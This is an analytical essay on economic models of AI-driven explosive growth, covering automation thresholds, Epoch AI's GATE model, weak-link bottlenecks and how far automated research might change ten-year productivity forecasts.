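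Davidson and colleagues take their estimates of the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a newer study by Ho and colleagues. Growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector, according to a summary in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. That is far below the two thirds of production in the worked example above.

A stripped-down version of the model, which is not their own calibration, shows how the threshold can be so low. Let AI tasks run on effective compute: the number of chips, times the quality of the chips, times the efficiency of the software. If AI does 10% of the tasks in a sector, 1% more effective compute raises what the sector does by 0.1%. Using the ratios in the previous table, with a cautious value of 1 for software, the combined strength of the loops is

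1 × share of software research + 5 × share of chip research + 0.5 × share of other research + 1 × share of production

where each share is the part of that work that AI does. Growth accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. The 0.5 for other research is the loop gain of 0.51 from the worked example. Production counts for 1 because extra output buys extra chips.

| What AI automates | Strength | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
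| All research except software and chips | 0.51 | Level effect |
| 5% of everything | 0.38 | Somewhat faster steady growth |
| 13.3% of everything | 1.00 | Threshold |
| All production, no research | 1.00 | Fast, constant growth |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 | Accelerating growth |

The four weights sum to 7.5, and 1 ÷ 7.5 is 13.3%, close to the published figure. Chips account for two thirds of the sum. The worked example had a high threshold because its machines improved only through general technology, whereas here every automated task benefits from decades of unusually fast progress in computing.

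The 13% threshold is therefore only as reliable as the estimate for chips. If the weight on chip research were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 28%. In the summary, automating a chip research task has about ten times the effect of automating a production task, compared with five times in the simplified formula, but chip research has the largest effect in both.

Below the threshold, growth accelerates more sharply as automation increases. In the simplified version, automating 5% of everything makes long-run output growth about 1.5 times as fast. Automating 10% makes it 3.6 times as fast, and 12% almost nine times. A forecaster who extrapolated linearly from the effect of the first few per cent would badly underestimate the effect of further automation.

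Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case similar to what AI companies say they are aiming for, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. Under the simplified formula, growth would also accelerate, even if the weight on software were as low as 0.7, because the other sectors supply the remaining 0.3.

The short time follows mainly from how fast software already improves. The formula for the date of an explosion divides by the starting growth rate, which was 1% a year in the earlier table. If the computing that AI needs halves every year, however, software efficiency grows by about 70% a year in continuous terms. The formula then gives a little under six years, even with λ at 1 and β at 0.75, a gap of only 0.25. The date therefore depends on extrapolating the present pace of software progress, and it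 would be much later if that pace fell once the easiest improvements had run out.

### When some tasks stay slow

Explosive progress in AI software would not automatically cause similar growth in GDP. If AI does 5% of production tasks and effective compute rises a thousandfold, output in the simplified model rises directly by 41%. A millionfold rise in compute doubles output. The model reaches a singularity in output because effective compute grows past any limit and because the model assumes that enough of one input can make up for a shortage of others.

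That assumption is generous. If tasks are instead complements, an economy with unlimited translation still needs bricklayers, and bricklaying limits its output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a common way to represent this, infinite productivity in 5% of tasks raises output by at most about 11%, even after the workers it frees have moved to other tasks.

Aghion and colleagues argue that even a superintelligent AI would raise output without limit only if it could also improve physical technology without limit. They note that computers perform about 100 billion times as many operations per second as they did during the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get.

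Research has its own bottlenecks, which differ between fields. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. A cancer researcher, for example, may have to wait years for the results of a trial, and adding more AI researchers would not make the patients respond sooner. Automating AI research, where most steps take place on computers, is therefore a much smaller achievement than automating all research.

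Bottlenecks matter less if machines keep taking over the slow tasks. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automating a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year lets a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If that fraction is 1% and the elasticity is 0.5, effective research effort grows by 2% a year without any population growth. With β at 3, technology then grows steadily by about 0.7% a year. Growth would accelerate only if automation sped up or covered every research task.

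Davidson and colleagues reach the compatible conclusion that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti, who calibrate a model with strong bottlenecks to past automation, also find that growth accelerates, but "remarkably slow[ly]". Erdil and Besiroglu are more optimistic. They argue that a workforce of AI systems, which firms can expand by building more computers, would restore the increasing returns that made growth speed up in earlier centuries. All three groups accept that the feedback loop exists, and disagree mostly about how soon machines will do the tasks that slow it down.

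## Epoch's GATE model and growth without automated general research

A model can produce very fast growth without automated research. Korinek and Suh's 18% annual growth came from machines building more machines. The best-known detailed model of this kind is GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released it in March 2025 with the paper *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025). With the default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027.

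GATE holds TFP constant, and the only technologies that improve in it are computer hardware and AI software. Its high growth figure therefore doesn't include AI making discoveries across the economy. The word "endogenous" in the model's name suggests otherwise, because economists use it for growth that comes from research inside the model.

### The accumulation loop

In an ordinary economy, investment brings diminishing returns because firms can buy more machines but cannot produce more workers. A workshop that doubles its lathes but keeps the same staff makes less than twice as much. If AI systems can do the staff's work, the workshop can buy those too. Doubling both the lathes and the AI systems doubles output, and part of the extra output pays for more of both. This accumulation loop does not require any discoveries.

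Erdil and Besiroglu work out a simple version in their review of the debate about explosive growth. They keep technology fixed and divide investment between ordinary capital and computers that run AI workers. Leaving out wear and tear, their equations give

growth rate = constant × s × c^(−0.7)

Here s is the share of output that people invest, c is the cost of enough computing to match one human worker, and 0.7 is the weight of labour in production. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. If people invest 20% of output, a normal share for a Western country, growth then reaches 30% a year.

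The cost of an AI worker is very uncertain. Some estimates of the brain's computation are ten times as high, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and lower growth to 6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so computing could be ten or a hundred times cheaper by the time AI can replace people. In either case, the growth rate in this model stays constant over time.

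They also raise an objection to their own argument. Doubling the world's population might double output without making anyone richer, and extra AI workers might likewise produce more of everything without producing anything better. They concede that explosive growth would be significantly harder if AI could not speed up research. But they note that most people consume far less than the richest people in their own country, so output could rise a great deal with existing technology. This seems a good answer for the first few doublings of output, but less convincing after that, because people can only use so many houses and cars of the kinds that already exist.

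### How GATE turns money into computing

GATE has three parts, which its authors call modules. In the first, money buys effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

The price of a unit of effective compute is 1 ÷ (H × S). H is the number of operations a year that a dollar's worth of hardware can perform, and S is how much each operation achieves compared with the start of the simulation. Better software improves every existing chip at once, whereas better hardware helps only the chips that people buy afterwards. Both improve through research:

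growth of H = θ_H · H^(−β_H) · (spending on hardware R&D)^λ_H

growth of S = θ_S · S^(−β_S) · (spending on software R&D)^λ_S

These are idea production functions like the one Jones uses for the whole economy, although Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues write φ where this section has β. Their default values are:

| | Hardware | Software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress at the start | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
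| R&D spending at the start | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| β | 0.077 | 0.32 |
| Highest possible efficiency, relative to the start | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

Progress slows further as a technology approaches its limit. When hardware is halfway to its limit, measured in factors of ten, the same research yields half the progress it otherwise would.

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues measured research effort in both equations as an amount of money so that they would not have to track human and AI researchers separately. A billion dollars therefore buys the same progress whoever does the work, even if an AI system could do a chip designer's job for a hundredth of the salary. So GATE does not explicitly model the automation of AI research either, although it has a limited idea feedback loop in which better computing raises output and higher output pays for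 more research into computing.

The default values make this loop fairly weak. Studies of a chess program had suggested a λ of about 0.4 for human labour. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues reduced it to 0.14 because doubling a research budget does not double the labour it pays for. Spending ten times as much on research therefore speeds up progress by only 38%. The lower λ also reduces the ratio of λ to β for software from 1.25 to 0.44, well below the 1 that software would need to accelerate without help from the rest of the economy.

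Buying chips quickly is also expensive in GATE, because factories and their suppliers take years to expand. At the default settings, doubling the world's computing power in one year raises the price per chip to ten times normal, and quadrupling it raises the price to a hundred times normal.

### From computing to output

The second module converts effective compute into work. Some of the compute goes to training, which makes AI capable of more tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers" that do the tasks AI has already learned.

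In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the size of the largest training run. At the default settings, AI needs about 10^36.5 operations of effective compute to learn every task, a figure based on rough comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. The largest run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10^25 operations. New tasks become possible from about 10^30.6 operations, and each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points to the share. Developers can also let a model compute for longer as it works, which can make up for a training run up to about 300 times smaller.

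The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount one worker needs. Each worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. At starting prices, the hardware for one worker costs a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest.

In the third module, people and digital workers produce output together with ordinary capital:

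Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

T combines all the tasks in the economy. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so tasks that only people can perform limit the total. A is total factor productivity (TFP). The equation can also include land or other natural resources, but their default weight is zero.

An imaginary "social planner" then divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner chooses the split that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time, with future consumption counting for less. More output leaves more to invest in AI, and the cycle repeats.

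### Why GATE leaves out general research

In a footnote, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues explain that this release of GATE "does not allow for the AI automation of research" that would affect output mainly through TFP. AI can take over a biologist's tasks in the model, but a million digital biologists never discover a drug and add to T in the same way as a million digital clerks.

The reason for the omission is mainly technical. If TFP could respond to research, output would often become infinite at a finite date. The planner compares plans by adding up the benefits of consumption over many decades, and infinite consumption makes this very difficult. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues add that they would probably need to model limits on energy, raw materials and heat to keep such growth within bounds. Korinek and Suh's results suggest the problem would be hard to avoid in GATE, where machines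 eventually do every production task.

The software that solves GATE would also make the change difficult. It starts with a trial plan for spending and computing, then improves the plan in small steps. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, an Epoch AI researcher calls this method a "clunky variant of gradient descent" and counts more than forty parameters.

Epoch's researchers left automated research out because its effects could be too large for their method, whereas Acemoglu did so because he expected little from it within ten years. Epoch's researchers think the omission may make their estimates too conservative. They list research outside computing as a priority for future work, partly to test whether growth would still level off after full automation, as it usually does in models that rely only on accumulation.

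The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) criticise the same gap in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They remark that AI in GATE takes over every job in the world, yet nobody uses it to invent anything outside computing. It also doesn't make existing equipment work better, for example by choosing when to heat a warehouse. Fradkin says the model is not optimistic enough in this respect.

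Epoch AI does not appear to have filled the gap since. Its *Impact Report 2025*, published in January 2026, lists GATE among the year's releases. In November 2026, Epoch's documentation still described the 2025 model and mentioned no later version. Epoch also cautioned there that GATE's results are not Epoch's forecasts, and that some unintuitive results may come from errors in the search for the best plan.

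### What the model predicts

The launch post, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), reports growth of 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3% a year while automation is under way. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, related growth to the share of tasks that AI can do:

| Settings | Share of tasks AI can do | Growth of world output per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 30% | Above 20% |
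| Default | Roughly 50–70% | Above 30% |
| Three dampening options on | 40% | 12% |
| Three dampening options on | Close to 100% | Above 30% |

The first dampening option makes the planner undervalue research into computing by a factor of ten, because companies capture only part of its benefits. In the second, investors think there is an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from moving to other tasks when AI takes over their own. With all three, growth is still 12%, which would match the best years of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

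Potlogea and Ho had expected the tasks left to people to hold growth back more. A rough calculation shows why they do not. Suppose that digital workers are unlimited in every task AI can do, that people move to the remaining tasks, and that the amount of ordinary capital stays the same. With GATE's default settings, a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu's review then gives the following levels of output, compared with an economy where AI does 10% of tasks:

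| Share of tasks AI does | Output |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.5 times as high |
| 50% | 2.6 times |
| 70% | 6 times |
| 90% | 38 times |

Each task that AI takes over frees people to do the tasks that are still scarce, so automating later tasks adds more to output than automating earlier ones. Each step raises the level of output once rather than permanently raising its growth rate, but several large increases in quick succession look like very fast growth.

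The growth rate therefore depends on the pace of automation as well as the share of tasks automated. If AI went from 30% to 40% of tasks in one year, output would rise by up to 29%. If it went from 30% to 32%, output would rise by about 5%, or nearly 8% if firms added ordinary capital in proportion. Potlogea and Ho's result of 20% growth at 30% automation assumes that automation is moving quickly, as it does in GATE, so it is not a general rule about what happens when AI can do 30% of tasks.

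Potlogea and Ho themselves call the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely and describe the model's early results as "far too aggressive to be plausible". They argue for moderate confidence in both directions, and find it hard to see how anyone could be nearly certain that explosive growth will or will not happen this century.

### The planner's $25 trillion

Automation moves quickly in GATE largely because the planner spends so much on AI. Potlogea and Ho report that the optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. They explain that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so an investor would gain enormously by automating all that work sooner. The figure is also high because expanding quickly is expensive. At such high levels of spending, a hundredfold increase buys only about three times as many chips in the same year.

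Actual spending was far lower. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies had capital expenditure of $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out other companies, but neither difference could explain a gap of more than sixtyfold.

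Part of the gap comes from the planner, who acts for the whole world, knows in advance how automation will unfold and values every benefit to society. Real companies compete, pay taxes and keep only some of the gains. Yet Potlogea and Ho found that undervaluing research barely changed the initial investment. Adding uncertainty about how far automation could go cut that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still many times what companies spend. They suggest other explanations, including fear of regulation, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and flaws in GATE that investors can see.

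Epoch treats the gap between GATE's investment plan and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That may be true. The plan is what an ideal planner would invest rather than a prediction of what companies will do, so low spending cannot show that it was wrong. But GATE's dates assume that the world follows the plan. The world spent nowhere near $25 trillion in 2025, so the forecast for 2027 no longer has a basis, even if the rest of the model is sound.

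Benzell and Fradkin also dislike the planner. Benzell argues that its main effect is to set the world's saving rate, and that letting users choose the rate would be clearer. A single planner doesn't represent how full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do, or how governments could change total saving by running deficits.

They also tried the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed and still got growth of about 10% a year by 2030. This weakens the claim that fast growth is a robust result. If no permitted setting produces slow growth, the model's results are only weak evidence that slow growth is unlikely.

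### Robots, land and other limits

GATE assumes that software can replace people in every task, including mining and nursing, without any extra equipment. When explaining at launch why some of the model's results are unrealistic, Epoch AI acknowledged that robots would probably be needed. Leaving out this equipment could greatly affect the results. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the cost in their formula would rise from $15,000 to $115,000, and growth would fall from 30% a year to about 7%. This is a pessimistic case, because many jobs need no robot and mass production would make robots cheaper.

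Automation would also take time. Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell reasons that even if AI could do all office work tomorrow, only perhaps a quarter of all work could be automated without new machinery, and nobody could build the robots for the rest in two years. Fradkin compares this to the slow spread of electric cars, which have still not replaced the existing fleet.

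The two also object that GATE uses a single elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so bus driving and hedge trimming substitute for each other as well as any other two tasks do. A few tasks that nothing else can replace might limit the economy far more than an average elasticity would imply. The elasticity also never changes, although people and AI may work together quite differently as AI improves.

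The measure of effective compute is similarly simplified. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish between an algorithm that makes AI cheaper and one that lets it do something new. It also leaves out training data, which could run short, and delays in moving data between chips, which could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. Under the default settings, AI needs a training run near the top of that range to do its first new tasks, unless it makes up the difference by computing for longer while doing them.

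Erdil and Besiroglu's review covers many of the wider objections to explosive growth. It appeared before GATE and rates how likely each objection is to be decisive:

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's main reply | Would it prevent explosive growth? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments restrict AI | The incentives to use it are enormous, and Britain failed to stop its industrial machinery from spreading abroad | Unlikely |
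| Land, energy or capital run short | There is room for output to grow about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | A transition of 30 to 40 years is about the slowest that seems plausible | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work without supervision | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, with strong bottlenecks | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too difficult | The accumulation loop does not need it | Very unlikely |
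| Statistics fail to record the growth | The errors would have to be very large and all in one direction | Unlikely |

The figure for land and energy rests on simple comparisons. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and towns and buildings cover only 1.5% of habitable land. At 30% growth a year, output would take over 17 years to rise a hundredfold. These comparisons show that physical limits leave room for explosive growth, but they give little indication of how quickly people could build the power stations and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu address that speed by citing China, whose economy sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached 15% in single years. Explosive growth would require the whole world economy to grow at twice China's best rate.

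Even if each obstacle is unlikely, it can be likely that at least one occurs. These obstacles overlap, though, because many of them amount to people keeping some essential tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. Both later worked on GATE, so the review and the model should not count as independent opinions.

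Their rating for research is the most relevant to institutional forecasts. They think it very unlikely that the difficulty of finding ideas would prevent explosive growth, because AI workers could multiply even if technology did not improve. But this depends on AI workers being cheap. If robots and energy made them expensive, growth would depend much more on research to bring the cost down.

### Does broad automation matter more than research?

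Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked on GATE, go further in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect most of AI's economic value to come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They dispute the view that most of it will come from research, which they attribute to leaders of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five ways in which AI could benefit humanity, and Erdil and Barnett count three of them as research.

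Their first argument is that R&D accounts for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity, according to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jones's breakdown of US growth attributes about half of the total to research, if one includes the growth of the population that supplies researchers. Benefits that spill over to other firms may explain part of the difference. Past growth came from research by people, so even an accurate figure would not show how much research would contribute if machines could expand it a thousandfold.

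The second argument is about timing. Erdil and Barnett point out that besides reasoning, researchers plan projects, work with images and equipment, and keep track of a problem for months. By the time AI can do all of this, it should be able to do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth far more in total than research.

This is a strong argument against forecasts in which AI replaces all scientists and hardly anyone else. It is weaker for research done entirely on computers, such as work on AI software. AI might learn to do that work long before it can repair a roof, and it could then speed up progress in AI while most jobs stayed as they were. AI that can do only half of a researcher's tasks can also speed up research considerably.

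Today's wages are also a poor guide to how automating a job would affect growth, because firms with automated researchers could pay for far more research and everyone could use the results. One of the two authors wrote in the post's discussion that AI would eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything, and that this did not undermine their thesis. But if AI can do everything, research determines whether growth stays at a high constant rate, as in the accumulation loop, or keeps rising. Broad automation could therefore supply most of the gains in the first decade or two, and research could supply most of the later ones.

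If Erdil and Barnett are right, leaving research out of a ten-year forecast is a smaller error than it seems. But their argument offers little support for the institutional forecasts, because most of them also leave out the accumulation loop. In Acemoglu's formula, output is never invested in more AI workers, and in the IMF model that Cerutti and colleagues used, it is invested only in ordinary capital, which cannot replace the people who work with it.

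## Whether including research would change a ten-year forecast

Erdil and Barnett's argument about timing, like Acemoglu's, implies that leaving research out of a ten-year forecast makes little difference. The idea production function can help check this because it gives a figure for each year as well as for the long run.

### The same improvement counted two ways

Suppose AI makes research 50% more effective, so that existing researchers and laboratories achieve what 50% more of them would have achieved without it. Research costs 3.5% of GDP, roughly the US figure. Without AI, TFP would grow by 1% a year, close to the US average since 1987. λ is 1 and β is 3, as in Jones's estimates.

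Acemoglu's method, which rests on Hulten's theorem, weights the improvement by its share of costs. The same research now takes only two thirds of the resources (1 ÷ 1.5), which saves a third of its cost:

TFP gain = 1/3 × 3.5% ≈ 1.2%

The economy gets this gain once.

The other method assumes that society goes on spending as much on research and gets more of it. Let a be the level of technology relative to its path without AI. Then

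growth of A = 1% × 1.5 ÷ a³

At the start a is 1, so technology grows by 1.5% a year, and growth then drifts back towards 1%. The solution after t years is

a³ = 1.5 − 0.5 × e^(−0.03t)

After ten years, e^(−0.3) is 0.74, so a³ is 1.13 and a is 1.041. TFP is therefore about 4% higher than it would have been without the rise in research effort. In the long run, the last term approaches zero and a approaches the cube root of 1.5, or 1.14. For a tenfold rise in research effort, 10 and 9 replace 1.5 and 0.5 in the formula.

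| Gain in TFP | Research effort up 50% | Research effort up tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted by cost, once | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Through new ideas, after 5 years | 2.3% | 31% |
| After 10 years | 4.1% | 49% |
| After 20 years | 7.0% | 72% |
| In the long run | 14% | 115% |

Adding the two kinds of gain together would count the same saving twice, because society can either spend it on something else or use it for more research. More research becomes the better use after about two and a half years. Each year's research budget of 3.5% of GDP buys a lasting 1% improvement in productivity, so getting 50% more research for the same money is worth far more than cutting the budget by a third.

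The 4.1% gain is about 0.4 percentage points a year, six times Acemoglu's estimate for all production tasks. It is probably somewhat too high, because it assumes that research accounts for all TFP growth. In Jones's breakdown of US history, research accounts for about three quarters of it, which would bring the gain nearer to 3%.

Uncertainty about β matters little over ten years. Raising β from 1 to 6 lowers the ten-year gain only from 4.8% to 3.4%, but it lowers the long-run gain from 50% to 7%. The value of λ matters more, since halving it cuts the ten-year gain to about 2%. The difficulty of measuring how fast ideas get harder to find is therefore a poor reason to leave research out of a ten-year forecast, though it is a good reason to distrust century-long projections.

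The idea feedback loop also has a limited effect over ten years. If research budgets rose in proportion to output, and firms added capital as soon as technology improved, the ten-year gain would be 4.6% instead of 4.1% for the 50% improvement, and 73% instead of 49% for the tenfold rise. Unless AI improves research enormously, a ten-year forecast that omits research mostly misses the direct effect of faster discovery.

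### Delays between discovery and use

These figures assume that AI improves research overnight and that firms use every discovery immediately. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households. In the talk slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds self-driving cars as an example that is still unfinished more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 contest.

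If a discovery takes d years to affect output, output in year 10 of the example reflects only what researchers knew in year 10 − d, although they can build on the discovery straight away. AI will probably improve research gradually, so the last two rows of this table assume that the improvement arrives in equal steps over the decade.

| Gain in TFP after ten years | Research effort up 50% | Research effort up tenfold |
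| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate improvement, no delay | 4.1% | 49% |
| Immediate improvement, 5-year delay | 2.3% | 31% |
| Immediate improvement, 10-year delay | 0% | 0% |
| Gradual improvement, no delay | 2.2% | 31% |
| Gradual improvement, 5-year delay | 0.6% | 10% |

With gradual improvement and a five-year delay, the 50% improvement raises TFP by 0.6% after ten years and 4.1% after twenty. The ten-year gain is about as large as Acemoglu's estimate for production and smaller than the 1.2% cost saving. A forecaster who expects a moderate improvement can therefore leave it out of a ten-year estimate without much harm, but a tenfold improvement is hard to ignore even with both delays.

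Using a single delay for all research is crude. A better algorithm can reach its users within weeks, while a new drug may need a decade of trials and a new kind of power station may take even longer. The average delay could shorten if AI mostly speeds up work on software. The historical cases are also an imperfect comparison, because they describe how long whole technologies took to spread. Many discoveries are small improvements to existing products, and these can reach customers with the next model.

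### Weak links in production

Even discoveries that reach the market quickly may add little to output if other parts of the economy stay as they are. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) has the most detailed model of these bottlenecks, which they call "weak links".

How tightly a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

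(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Their preferred value is 0.3, so they find that even unlimited, perfect office work would make the economy less than a fifth richer. But the formula leaves the former office workers idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people and machines already doing them, the gain would be close to 80%. That is an upper limit because retraining takes time, but some workers would surely move within ten years.

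### What past automation contributed

In the first half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti examine how much of past growth came from automation. A firm replaces workers with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because the machine improves much faster than people do. In US private business, the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They calculate that 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have been lost if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

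This matters for the institutional forecasts because Acemoglu's formula leaves out later improvements to work that machines already do. On this account, most of the benefit comes from those improvements, and many of them come from research. A forecast of cheaper production therefore depends on an assumption about research, even if the forecaster never mentions research.

The 87% figure is much less certain than it looks. Nobody kept records of which tasks machines did in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the measured lead of machines over workers in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation contributed much. Jones and Tonetti's January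 draft put the lost growth at 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. In February the estimate was "around half", according to the Markus' Academy seminar summary *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

### Slow acceleration with automated research

The second half of the paper simulates the future, starting in 2020. New ideas make machines more productive, firms then automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. The idea production function uses λ = 1 and β = 3, as in the worked example. Jones and Tonetti run the model twice. In one run, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business as a whole. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry.

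| Version | Past patterns continue: income above trend in 2040 | In 2060 | All machines improve like computers: growth in 2030 | In 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January draft | 4% | 19% | Not simulated | Not simulated |
| March draft | 3% | 13% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| May slides | 4% | 15% | 7.3% | 13% |

If past patterns continue, automated research makes growth accelerate for decades, but few people would notice before the middle of the century. This run's long-term results are very sensitive to the inputs. Growth eventually explodes with the values from the January draft, after about 178 years by a rough formula, but with the March values it only rises slowly towards 19% a year. The figure for 2040 changed by just one percentage point between the two drafts.

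*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, draws the conclusion in its title from Jones's article on the same ideas. That conclusion fairly describes the first run but not the second, in which income is already 40% above trend after ten years. A little over half of those 40 points comes from the starting growth rate, which is 4.2% instead of 2% because machines improve faster from the first day, and the rest comes from acceleration. US private business output grew by only 2.6% in 2025, so the dates in this run make more sense as years after some future starting point.

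Neither run isolates what happens if AI automates research ahead of everything else. The model gives research the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it cannot represent machines doing half of all science but only a tenth of other work. The January draft came closer with a run in which AI also raises research productivity by 25% beyond what past automation would suggest. In that run, income is 22% above trend after 20 years instead of 4%, which Jones and Tonetti call a "first-order" effect.

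By the simple formula used earlier, the same improvement would raise TFP by under 4% in 20 years. The gap arises mainly because ideas have a much stronger effect in the January model, where each 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes machines over 6% more productive. The effect has to be this strong partly to offset an unexplained decline of 1.5% a year in other productivity. The March draft shrinks that decline to 0.6% a year and does not repeat the run, so the 22% is best treated as a high estimate. But the run shows that a model can include "weak links" and still produce a large effect from research.

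### How fast the weak links disappear

A task stops being a weak link of the human kind once a machine can do it. The abstract of the article by Jones states that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks, which delays the large gains. How long that takes depends on the pace of automation, and the March draft contains a formula for it. As long as capital's share of income is stable, and leaving aside the decline in other productivity,

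growth of income per person ≈ 0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The number 1.43 is 1 ÷ (1 − σ) with σ = 0.3, and the 0.5% is how fast people improve.

| Automation rate | Growth of income per person |
| --- | --- |
| 1.7% a year (private business in the model) | 2.9% |
| 4% (computer industry in the model) | 6.2% |
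| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 29% |

Davidson and co-authors' reply to the bottleneck argument relies on fast automation. Going by the table, growth near 30% a year across the whole economy would require machines to take over a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, about twelve times the rate that Jones and Tonetti use for private business.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, thinks something like this will happen. The blogger accepts the model but expects general-purpose robots around the end of the decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040. After that, the remaining weak links, such as energy, would mostly not involve human labour, so a low elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks would no longer slow growth. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, think people will probably still do some tasks for several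 decades, such as rewiring an old building or helping a confused patient through the night.

This reply correctly identifies robots as the crux, but its evidence is weaker. The post cites benchmarks in which AI completes increasingly long cognitive tasks and claims that the pattern extends to physical ones. Software for robots may well improve at a similar pace, but manufacturers would also have to build hundreds of millions of robots, which is hard to fit into a ten-year forecast. Replacing human labour also would not remove every bottleneck. Growth could still be slow if energy or permits for new factories limited output.

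### Weak links in research

The slow steps in research that Benjamin Jones emphasises affect how plausible the two shocks in the worked example are. Suppose that research tasks substitute for one another as poorly as Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy, that AI does its share of them instantly, and that researchers move to the remaining tasks. AI would then have to take over about a quarter of research work, measured by cost, to raise research effort by 50%, and about 80% to raise it tenfold.

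AI research could be slowed by shortages of computing power and data, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people may still have to choose which experiments are worth running. They calculate that progress in AI would speed up by itself, without more staff or computing power for training, if each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and note that the figure has been rising.

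They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. An AI system might become very good at making AI training more efficient, where a computer can score every attempt, without improving nearly as much at nursing or running a factory. The feedback loop inside AI laboratories could then be strong while GDP barely changed.

### Are the parameters for an explosion unlikely?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, by Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), provides a different argument for leaving acceleration out of forecasts. They add AI to the idea production function in three ways: as a tool that makes researchers more productive, as an increase in the effective number of researchers, and as an aid to building on earlier discoveries. In their simulations based on US data, a growth explosion needs "very specific and perhaps unlikely" combinations of parameter values, and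 they conclude that it is not imminent.

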